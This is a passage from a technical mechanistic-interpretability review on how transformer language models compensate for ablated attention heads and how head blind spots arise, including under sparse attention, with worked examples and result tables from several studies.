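Of the 81 later components that the neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). A backup component that stayed inactive until the signal vanished would not have produced a straight line. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach responded linearly, all with negative slopes.

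This is good evidence that some "backup" behaviour already occurs in the intact model, but weaker evidence that a single explanation covers all self-repair. The researchers tested only one kind of question, and they chose components whose output visibly favours or disfavours words such as "true".

### Repair on ordinary text

The studies of names and facts used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda instead measured self-repair on a million tokens from Pythia-1B's training data. They ablated each head separately by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text. For many heads in the later layers, the logit of the correct next token fell by less than the head's direct contribution to it.

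The results on individual tokens were very noisy. Repair was sometimes negligible and sometimes larger than the head's original contribution, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. Some heads with large direct contributions showed no clear relation between contribution and loss. An average over many inputs is therefore a poor guide to whether later layers repaired a head on the inputs in its gap.

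Even heads in Pythia's last layer showed some repair, although no later component reads their output. The cause is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale S that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new scale S′ is smaller too and every remaining contribution counts for more:

```
change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution
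```

If the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no component has changed what it does.

Rushing and Nanda tested one head in the smaller Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with resampled outputs, 99% with averages and 100% with zeros. Across many layers and models, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they treat this figure as only a rough guide. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the repair they examined to normalisation, so the share evidently depends on what the researcher removes and how they measure the response.

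A few neurons account for much of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda removed a late head and looked at the 11,008 neurons of the final MLP. The neuron that repaired most made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in more than 40% of cases. Many of these neurons had been offsetting the head's effect and did so less after its removal. The neurons responsible vary between inputs. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so blocking this kind of repair requires freezing the whole MLP rather than a fixed list of neurons.

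### Later attention can change for the worse

A change in a later head's attention is not always a repair. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 Medium short descriptions of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one, which it got right 49.6% of the time. Three heads in layers 11 and 12 picked up which object the question was about. Blocking these heads from attending to that object reduced accuracy to 35%, about chance for three colours. When random heads in nearby layers were blocked in the same way, accuracy was 49.9%.

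Blocking the three heads also changed where the answer-copying heads in later layers attended. When the right colour came first or third in the description, but not when it came second, the five most important of these heads attended to it less and to the wrong colours more. This shift passed the damage on, so an analyst who sees later attention move also needs to check whether it moved towards the right answer.

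The opposite experiment used three heads in layers 12 and 13 of GPT-2 Medium. In the name task, these heads mark the positions that later heads should avoid. On the colour questions, they spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike. When the researchers forced them to attend to the two wrong colours, later heads attended less to those colours, and accuracy rose to 81.5%. An earlier head's attention can therefore partly determine where later heads attend, and a blind spot could have the same kind of effect.

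### Recovering from damaged inputs

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged the input instead of the model. They trained an attention-only transformer with ten layers of eight heads to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. The training sequences were all undamaged. At test time, Garg and Beck replaced some of the numbers with zeros, always leaving the last number intact.

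They then tested whether recovery depended on particular heads by making four, six or all eight heads in a layer attend evenly to all earlier positions. They did this to one layer at a time and averaged the accuracy over the ten layers.

| Numbers replaced by zero | Accuracy with normal heads | Accuracy with all eight heads in a layer attending evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
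| 50% | 22.6% | 22.5% |

The largest drop with four or six heads was from 22.6% to 18.9%. Garg and Beck conclude that recovery draws on what has accumulated in the residual stream and does not depend on any particular group of heads within a layer.

Averaging over layers could hide one essential layer, but it probably doesn't here. If damaging one layer had reduced accuracy to zero and damaging any other had no effect, average accuracy at 10% damage would have fallen from 94.9% to about 85%. The average could still hide a smaller dependence on one layer. This test is also milder than removing a head's output, because a head that attends evenly still passes on an average of the earlier positions.

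The study changed only one layer at a time, so later layers could have compensated for the change, but it does not show which components, if any, did. The models were also trained with 10% dropout, which may have made them somewhat tolerant of missing information even though their training sequences were undamaged.

The model may also answer correctly because the input is redundant. In 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, any two intact neighbours give the step and the last number gives the starting point, so no single number in the middle is needed. The same could be true of a position in a head's blind spot. If another position holds the same information, the model can answer correctly without parallel coverage or self-repair. An analyst can rule this out by using inputs where only the ignored position determines the answer, and checking that editing that position changes the correct answer.

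### Separating repair from coverage

To separate changes in later components from the effect of normalisation, an analyst saves the attention patterns, each component's direct contribution and the final normalisation scale from a normal run, then repeats the run without head A. When the saved scale is used for both runs, the contributions of the other heads in A's layer should be identical, so any difference indicates a bug in the code. Any change in the later components' contributions is repair or breakage. Any change in the output that the components' changes don't explain comes from normalisation.

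*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) breaks down repair by source for the name task in GPT-2 XL. Removing the ten heads that contributed most to copying the name led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 logits, other heads and MLPs 0.51, and normalisation the rest.

Next, the analyst removes A again but freezes every later head's attention pattern at its saved values. In the invented example, the logit was 4.0 with A and 2.8 without it. If freezing the patterns lowers it to 2.3, later heads had been recovering 0.5 by changing where they attend. Later heads can still write something different from the same positions, and MLPs can still change, so the analyst should also freeze the outputs of all later components. With those outputs and the final scale fixed, the logit must fall by exactly 2.0, A's direct contribution.

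Repeating this for B inside A's gap is useful. If removing B hurts performance only a little when later layers can respond, but a lot when they are frozen, then B was supplying the answer in the normal run and later layers can compensate when it is removed. The frozen result can also mislead, because if a later head normally passes on B's information, freezing that head hides B's indirect contribution, so both results are worth reporting.

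Gupta and colleagues tested how much freezing matters in Pythia models of six sizes. They removed enough name-copying heads to take away about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then held selected later heads at their normal outputs. The table shows how many logits the right name's lead fell by in three of the models.

| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Later heads free | Backup heads held | Backup and suppressing heads held |
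|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, removing the heads seemed to do no harm, and the lead grew slightly. Most of the loss appeared only when the researchers froze both groups of later heads. In the largest model, repair hid about a third of the loss. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the frozen run lost about twice what the researchers had removed. Unfrozen components could still react to the frozen ones, so a partly frozen model is not a neutral baseline.

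Larger models repaired less partly because they had less suppression to release. In the normal run, the suppressing heads reduced the right name's lead by about 25% at 410 million parameters, but only about 5% at 12 billion. Backup responses were also harder to locate in the larger model. One head supplied 90% of the positive response at 1 billion parameters, while it took 34 heads to supply the same share at 12 billion. The comparison used only one sentence pattern, but it is a good reason not to assume that a large model will compensate for a failed head as well as a small one does.

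### Why a natural miss may be different

When a head misses a position, it still writes an output, copied from the other positions it attends to. Ablation replaces this output with an artificial one, and later layers may react to the replacement itself, which Li and Janson call spoofing. To limit this, Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation.

Some repair probably depends on this artificial change. A head that attends to the wrong word still writes a vector of ordinary size, so the final scale may hardly move. Backup heads attend less to a name when earlier heads are already copying it. If a name mover copied the wrong name, they might stay mostly inactive, whereas removing the name mover would activate them. This is a guess based on how they respond to removal, not a measured result.

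Repair can also occur when heads are damaged but not removed. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten name-copying heads in the 410-million-parameter model to 4 bits, using a deliberately poor rounding method. The heads still worked but contributed 1.70 logits less, while the right name's lead fell by only 0.54. The straight lines in Ahmad and colleagues' results also imply that the response to a partial loss of signal is proportional to the loss.

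Natural misses create a further problem because any response by later layers is already part of the normal run. Suppose head A contributes nothing on an input in the gap, and C and D already contribute 0.8 and −0.2, as they did after A's removal in the first example. Removing A changes nothing, so the measured self-repair is zero, even though C and D together contribute 0.8 more than they would if A had found the right position.

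The analyst can expose this repair by correcting A instead of removing it. Merullo and colleagues' method of forcing a head's attention can put A's attention on the position it missed, and the later layers then respond to the corrected output. If A now writes 2.0 towards the right answer, B's contribution stays at 1.5, and the logit rises by only 1.2, later components had been making up the other 0.8. Forcing A's attention will not help if its OV circuit writes nothing useful from that position, as with a sorting head outside its own range of numbers. The analyst then has to insert A's output from a similar input with the same right answer, on which A worked correctly.

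## Looking for blind spots in large language models

Every test so far starts from a description of a head's job. In a model that only sorts lists, that job is mostly clear from the task. A large language model has hundreds or thousands of heads and must continue any kind of text, so an analyst usually has to guess a head's job from its behaviour. A head may also have several jobs or share one with other heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* suggests that heads take on more functions as models grow. If so, removing one head from a large model can disrupt several unrelated abilities.

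### Gaps that come from a wrong job description

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis, their tool for browsing a head's attention over many passages, to examine the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from each newline to the previous one. This head helps to measure line width, but on ordinary text they found two more behaviours. The tokenizer splits the years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token back to the first. It also attends between the parts of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

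Measuring the head's attention to the previous newline only from newline queries avoids finding a false blind spot. An analyst who knew only about line widths might instead average over all query positions. That average would be low, partly because at "776" the head attends to "1" instead. At "776", the head has no information to retrieve from the newline.

The head that handles years may have a real blind spot. Its attention on ordinary text, and the features behind its scores, suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tested the years one at a time in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The years 1987 to 1999 are split in the same way as the earlier ones (1987 becomes "1" and "987"), so they meet the first condition for a blind spot if the model needs the link between the two parts. The paper does not report whether another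 head makes this link, or whether the model's predictions get worse after 1986. The four-way removal test on matched sentences about 1950 and 1995 could answer both questions.

Another head from the same model seemed to pick out the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. It appeared to attend more broadly to whatever the model had marked as relevant to what it was about to write, such as the right sentiment label or the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single function, but could not describe it precisely enough to check it against every example. Without such a description, an analyst cannot list the positions the head ought to attend to, and so cannot measure its blind spots.

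A third head, which attends mostly between names of places, people and teams, seems to pick out the item that doesn't belong. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, though one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. If we had made the plausible guess that the head links a country to its cities, it would have appeared blind to almost everything it should find.

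Its weights support the second description. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities have an average cosine of 0.17. After W_Q and W_K are applied, the average is −0.47, while for cities in other countries it is about zero. This resembles L1H5 in GPT-2 Small, which attends to related words but not to the word itself. But many of the passages that activated the head did not fit the second description either, and Luger and colleagues regard that description as only part of what the head does.

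### Heads that share a count

The line-width head is part of a larger mechanism that comes close to parallel coverage. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. Its input is a sequence of tokens, with no running count of characters.

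Five heads in the first layer do most of the counting. The count read from their summed outputs explains 93% of the variance in the true count, compared with 97% for eleven heads in the first two layers. At the start of a line, each head attends to the last newline. After a certain number of tokens, it spreads its attention over recent tokens instead. The heads switch at different points, with L0H1 switching after about four tokens. A head writes a low count while it attends to the newline and a higher one after it switches, with an adjustment for the length of the tokens it attends to.

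L0H1 gives the newline little weight later in a line, and this low weight signals that the line has passed a certain length. The two heads with opposite preferences in the toy model also conveyed information through what they did not attend to.

A later layer has three "boundary" heads, which attend to the last newline when the current line is almost as long as the earlier ones. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line. The first head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17, so that head alone could not distinguish the two cases.

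| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 |
| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

Together, the three outputs distinguish all the distances that matter. The heads are in the same layer and read the same input, as coverage requires. But each head is only imprecise over part of the range, which is a looser kind of gap than ignoring a class of positions. The causal evidence is also about the group, not the individual heads. Gurnee and colleagues removed the two dimensions of the residual stream that hold the distance to the end of the line, and the loss rose sharply only where the next token was a newline. Removing one boundary head at a time and sorting the errors by distance would test how the heads divide the range.

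The researchers also built inputs that mislead the counting heads. They first looked at what else these heads do on ordinary text, and found that in git diffs, which record changes to code, the heads attend from a newline to the marker `@@`. In a diff, `@@` can be a sensible place to restart the count. They then inserted `@@` into wrapped prose without changing the length of the line. Heads that had attended from one newline to the previous one now also attended to `@@`, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break.

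To see whether any intrusion would do this, they tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. With the original prompt, the newline had a probability of 0.79. Most strings lowered it only moderately and left the newline as the top prediction. A few lowered it much more, and most of these were code delimiters such as `>>`, `}}` and `||`. Strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to change the prediction more.

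The inserted `@@` seems to draw attention weight away from the newline by scoring highly itself, although the study does not compare the newline's own score before and after the insertion. The counting heads share the work by covering different parts of the line, but the same input misleads several of them at once because they treat `@@` as a place to start counting.

Researchers can't easily repeat the experiment on GPT-2. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-2 models of all sizes got at most 19.7% of line breaks right, while the smaller Pythia-410m got 63.8%. It did not look at individual heads. Bassi and Tomar's *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* reports that how strongly heads transform counts to compare them depends on the model's architecture, so boundary heads like Haiku's may not exist in every model that wraps text well.

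### Induction heads that prefer different repeats

Induction heads are easier to study because their job is comparatively clear. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. Several induction heads in layer 15 divided their attention differently among the earlier copies:

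| Head | Copies it attends to |
|---|---|
| 1 | mostly the latest |
| 4 | all, about equally |
| 6 | mostly the first |
| 7 | all, including the tokens around the expected one |

Head 1 gives little weight to the early copies, but heads 4 and 6 in the same layer attend to them. When all the copies are identical, head 1 loses no information by ignoring the early ones. Its preference for the latest copy becomes a blind spot only if the copies differ in a way that makes an early one more useful.

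Saanum and Schulz came close to this case by scrambling the third copy, so that its order no longer predicted anything. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. In another test, they made three scrambled versions of the phrase and repeated each three times in a mixed order. Every version contained the same tokens, so only the preceding context showed which earlier copy to follow. At first, head 7 spread its attention over the earlier copies of all the versions. After the first few blocks, it attended mainly to copies of the current version.

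A type average over the whole text would mix these two phases and understate how well the head does later. The induction score uses exact repeats of random tokens, so it cannot distinguish these heads by how they choose among conflicting copies. The study examined only attention patterns, so it does not show whether the model depends on heads 4 and 6 when head 1 attends to a misleading copy. An analyst could test this by writing texts in which the latest copy is wrong and the first is right, then removing each head in turn.

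### Blind heads under sparse attention

The closest match to a blind spot in a large model comes from sparse attention, which some models use to save computation on long texts. Each query attends to only part of the text. A selector outside the head's QK circuit divides the text into blocks, estimates how useful each would be, and passes the blocks with the highest estimates to the head. The head then computes ordinary attention over those blocks and gives everything else a weight of zero.

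*Lost in a Few Heads* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies a family of 8-billion-parameter models built on MiniCPM4. The models have 32 layers with two key-value heads each. A key-value head is a group of 16 query heads that share their keys and values, and "head" here means such a group. In most of these models, each query reads 96 blocks of 64 tokens, or about 6,000 tokens out of a possible 32,000 or more. The models had to find one entry in a long list of near-identical lines, each pairing one random-looking code with another.

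Zhang and Chen compared the blocks that the selector picked with the blocks that would have received the most attention if the head had read everything. They kept the number of blocks the same. For each head they then computed

```
forfeited attention = (share of cases where the ideal choice keeps the right block
                       − share where the selector keeps it)
                      × average attention the head would give that block
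```

A head scores high only if it would attend to the right block but the selector drops that block. Three heads stood out, one each in layers 9, 16 and 22. In the first two, the selector kept the right block for only 19% and 24% of the queries tested. Zhang and Chen call them blind heads.

The selector fails because it averages keys over windows of 32 tokens before scoring them. Suppose the right block contains one token with a score of 20 and 63 tokens with a score of 0, while every token in a rival block scores 1. Under full attention, the right block gets nearly all the weight, because e²⁰ is about 485 million and the rival's exponentials sum to only 174. After averaging, the window with the decisive token scores 20/32, or about 0.63, and the rival's windows score 1. With enough such rivals, the selector drops the right block. In the blind heads of layers 9 and 16, the decisive token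 typically scored about 21 higher than the rest of its block.

Letting the three heads attend to the whole text repaired nearly all of the damage without any training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and text length | Sparse in all heads | Full in the three blind heads | Full in all other heads | Full in all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfLLM-V2-8B, 32K tokens | 63.1 | 96.0 | 65.2 | 97.8 |
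| MiniCPM4.1-8B, 32K tokens | 82.7 | 100.0 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B, 64K tokens | 54.1 | 97.5 | 61.8 | 97.1 |

Keeping the selection but scoring each token individually, with keys rounded to 4 bits, worked about as well. This supports the explanation, because it restores the detail that averaging removed, even though it makes each key less precise.

The fourth column of the table shows how well other heads cover for the three blind ones. Giving full attention to the other 61 heads, including the parallel head in each of the three layers, raised InfLLM-V2-8B's accuracy by only about two points. Zhang and Chen also gave full attention to one head at a time. The three blind heads gained 15.5, 23.0 and 17.0 points, and no other head gained more than 2.0. These three gains sum to 55.5 points, but the sparse model had at most about 37 points left to gain, so full attention in different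 blind heads must fix some of the same prompts. The three heads could have covered for one another, but the selector's weakness affects them all.

To choose which heads to repair in other models, they measured each head's effect on the answer directly. They blended each head's sparse output with its output under full attention, moved all the heads from one to the other in 16 steps, and added up how much each head's blend affected the log-probability of the right answer. They ignored the sign of each prompt's effect before averaging, so that positive and negative effects wouldn't cancel. In an earlier, simpler version of the measure, the layer 9 head ranked last of 64 with signs kept and second with signs ignored, because repairing it helped on some prompts and hurt on others.

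How many heads need repair depends on the selector:

| Model and selector | Heads flagged | Sparse | Full in flagged heads | Full in as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with SeerAttention-R | 18 of 288 | 29.8 | 97.7 | 31.4 |
| NSA-8B | 4 of 64 | 14.1 | 95.2 | 13.5 |
| Dash-8B | 13 of 64 | 66.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with MoBA | 513 of 1,152 | 21.1 | 89.6 | 50.5 |

MoBA scores long blocks by their average key in every query head, and its losses are too widespread for a few blind heads to explain. DeepSeek-V3.2 selects individual tokens, so it doesn't average keys, and it answered every question correctly at 32K, 64K and 128K tokens.

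A standard score for retrieval heads, which measures attention to the needed passage in a model with full attention, did not reliably find these heads. Two of its top three were wrong, and repairing those three raised accuracy from 65.5% to 81%, compared with 98% from repairing the blind heads. The probe's results also depended on the test text. It flagged no heads when the target was hidden among repeated filler sentences, because nothing resembled the target closely enough to displace it.

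Repairing the three heads with full attention also lowered some of InfLLM-V2-8B's scores, from 45.5 to 33.9 on finding the most common words in a text and from 41.2 to 38.0 on a question-answering test. Zhang and Chen suggest that when an answer depends on many tokens, the selected blocks may already give the head a better summary. Applying the 4-bit scorer only while the model writes its answer recovered less, reaching 85.6%, but did not lower the score on any of 17 tasks by more than a point.

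The same three heads appeared in all the MiniCPM4-based models, including some with different selectors. These models share a common ancestor and may have inherited the heads from it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. On a benchmark of long conversations, repairing the flagged heads of Qwen3-8B raised the score from 29.2 to 33.2, recovering a little over half of the loss relative to full attention, which scored 36.0. Qwen3-14B had lost less, and the repair with full attention recovered none of it.

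### Sound heads that unreliable heads outweigh

In the sparse models, the right information never reaches the heads that need it. A model can also fail when some of its heads have the right answer. *Failure by Interference* tested seven language models, with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, on completing code such as `print(str(str(123` with the right number of closing brackets. The models had to choose among four tokens, one each for one, two, three and four closing brackets. All seven were perfect with one or two, but the GPT-2 models got none of the four-bracket cases right.

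The researchers checked which of the four tokens each head's output favoured. In CodeLlama-7b, 34 of the 1,024 heads favoured the correct token at least 70% of the time for at least one number of brackets. Only one, L30H0, did so for all four numbers. It was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%. Most heads raised the scores of wrong tokens as well as the right one. The final answer came from the sum of many contributions, and the weak, partly wrong ones could outweigh the reliable ones.

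Multiplying the outputs of a few reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2 raised accuracy. With the ten best heads amplified, GPT-2 XL went from 0% to about 100% on both the three-bracket and four-bracket cases. In Pythia-6.9b, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough.

This complicates the four-way removal test. GPT-2 XL gave wrong answers even though it had heads that favoured the right ones, so a wrong answer with both heads present does not establish that nothing covers the gap. Before drawing that conclusion, an analyst should check whether a parallel head already pushes towards the right answer on the inputs the model gets wrong, and whether amplifying that head corrects the model's answers.

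Amplification has to target heads that write directly to the answer. In GPT-2 Medium, the researchers added five heads that work at earlier positions to the ten already amplified, and accuracy fell from about 100% to 4%. The method also never fixed GPT-2 Small's four-bracket errors, and the study could not find out why. All of its bracket prompts came from simple templates, so the gains on real code may be smaller. With 20 heads amplified, Llama2-7b's score on a standard coding test rose from 11.6% to 17.1%, but two other models' scores barely changed.

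### Jobs spread over several heads

The cases above treat a head as a unit with its own job or jobs. In small transformers, training can spread one computation over several heads, so a gap in one head's attention means little. Some researchers suspect that the same happens in large language models, and they call this attention superposition.

In this invented example, heads A and B write the same information with opposite signs, so the layer's output depends on the difference between their weights.

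| Position | Head A | Head B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed word | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Unrelated word | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Start token | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

Viewed alone, head A seems to prefer an unrelated word to the needed one, and head B seems to ignore the needed word. The unrelated word cancels when we take the difference between the two heads. If the start token holds no relevant information, only the needed word affects the output.

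Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for signs of this in an 18-layer model. They trained a replacement for an attention layer that breaks its work into 100,000 features. Each feature reads something at one position and writes something at another, and it moves information along its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns:

```
pattern_f(q, k) = Σ_h loading(f, h) × weight_h(q, k)
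```

The loadings, which can be negative, measure how much each head contributes to feature f. When each feature could use only one head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to match the layer equally well, and the features were harder to interpret. The researchers took this as moderate evidence that behaviours are spread over heads. In a separate experiment, training features on two layers together required about half as many active features as training on each layer alone. A group of heads that shares a job may therefore span several layers, and heads in different layers can respond to one another.

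An analyst could use such a pattern to measure a gap in a group by following the steps from the section on token types, with the feature's combined weight in place of a single head's. Because some loadings are negative, the combined weights may not sum to one, so an even share is no longer a meaningful baseline. A better baseline is the same feature's weight on correct targets outside the suspected gap.

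But direct evidence of superposition is still missing. Luger and colleagues wrote a year later that they knew of no confirmed case in a real language model. They don't count the line-breaking heads because each makes sense on its own. They also point out that a head with several jobs may not share any of them with other heads. A head can write to many directions in the residual stream, so later layers can tell its jobs apart without help from other heads.

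Replacement layers also can't explain why a group misses a position, because their features borrow the original heads' attention patterns, including the gaps. Jermyn and colleagues tried to train a wide layer of many simple heads that would learn its own patterns. Some of its heads resembled induction heads, but the results were messy and the training problems went unsolved. They also tried matching query features to key features one to one, but struggled to reproduce the real patterns with a small number of active features. Around a thousand induction features accounted for almost all of the performance, however many others they added. The researchers asked readers to treat all of these results as preliminary.

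QK attributions help explain why a head attends where it does by splitting its attention score into contributions from pairs of query and key features. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) combines them with a measure of how much each head contributes to a link between two features. An analyst could use both to find the heads that carry a piece of information on ordinary inputs, then check which of them stop carrying it in the blind spot and which feature pairs are missing from their scores.

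Kamath and colleagues give an example of heads that would look half blind if studied alone. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does when they don't. On the yellow question, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads. The first set then attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The study does not establish that the two sets are in the same layer, so this may not be parallel coverage, but the heads clearly divide the inputs between them.

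The method has a serious limitation for the study of blind spots, because it explains a position's score, while the position's weight also depends on the scores of other positions. The method gives attributions for those positions too, but the researchers have to look through them by hand to find what drew attention away. Luger and colleagues add that they have studied only one query and one key at a time, so they would miss a head that attends to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise. At least one head in the letter-counting puzzle works this way.

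The features also miss some causes because they don't capture every part of the model. In a multiple-choice example, these leftover terms obscured how the model had worked out which answer was correct. Self-repair, in which other heads compensate for a change, also complicates interventions on attention scores. Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3% to 10% of the heads to change an answer, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads.

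A more radical option is to study parts of a model's weights instead of heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the weights into such parts, most of which span several heads. In the paper's four-layer model, only about 205 of nearly 10,000 active parts matter at a typical position. The decomposition is still rough, though. With the unneeded parts removed, the model predicted text only as well as the original had after 8% to 27% of its training, depending on how they were removed. When the researchers searched harder for damaging ways to remove those parts, the predictions became far worse. A gap found in one of these parts could therefore come from the decomposition and not from the model.
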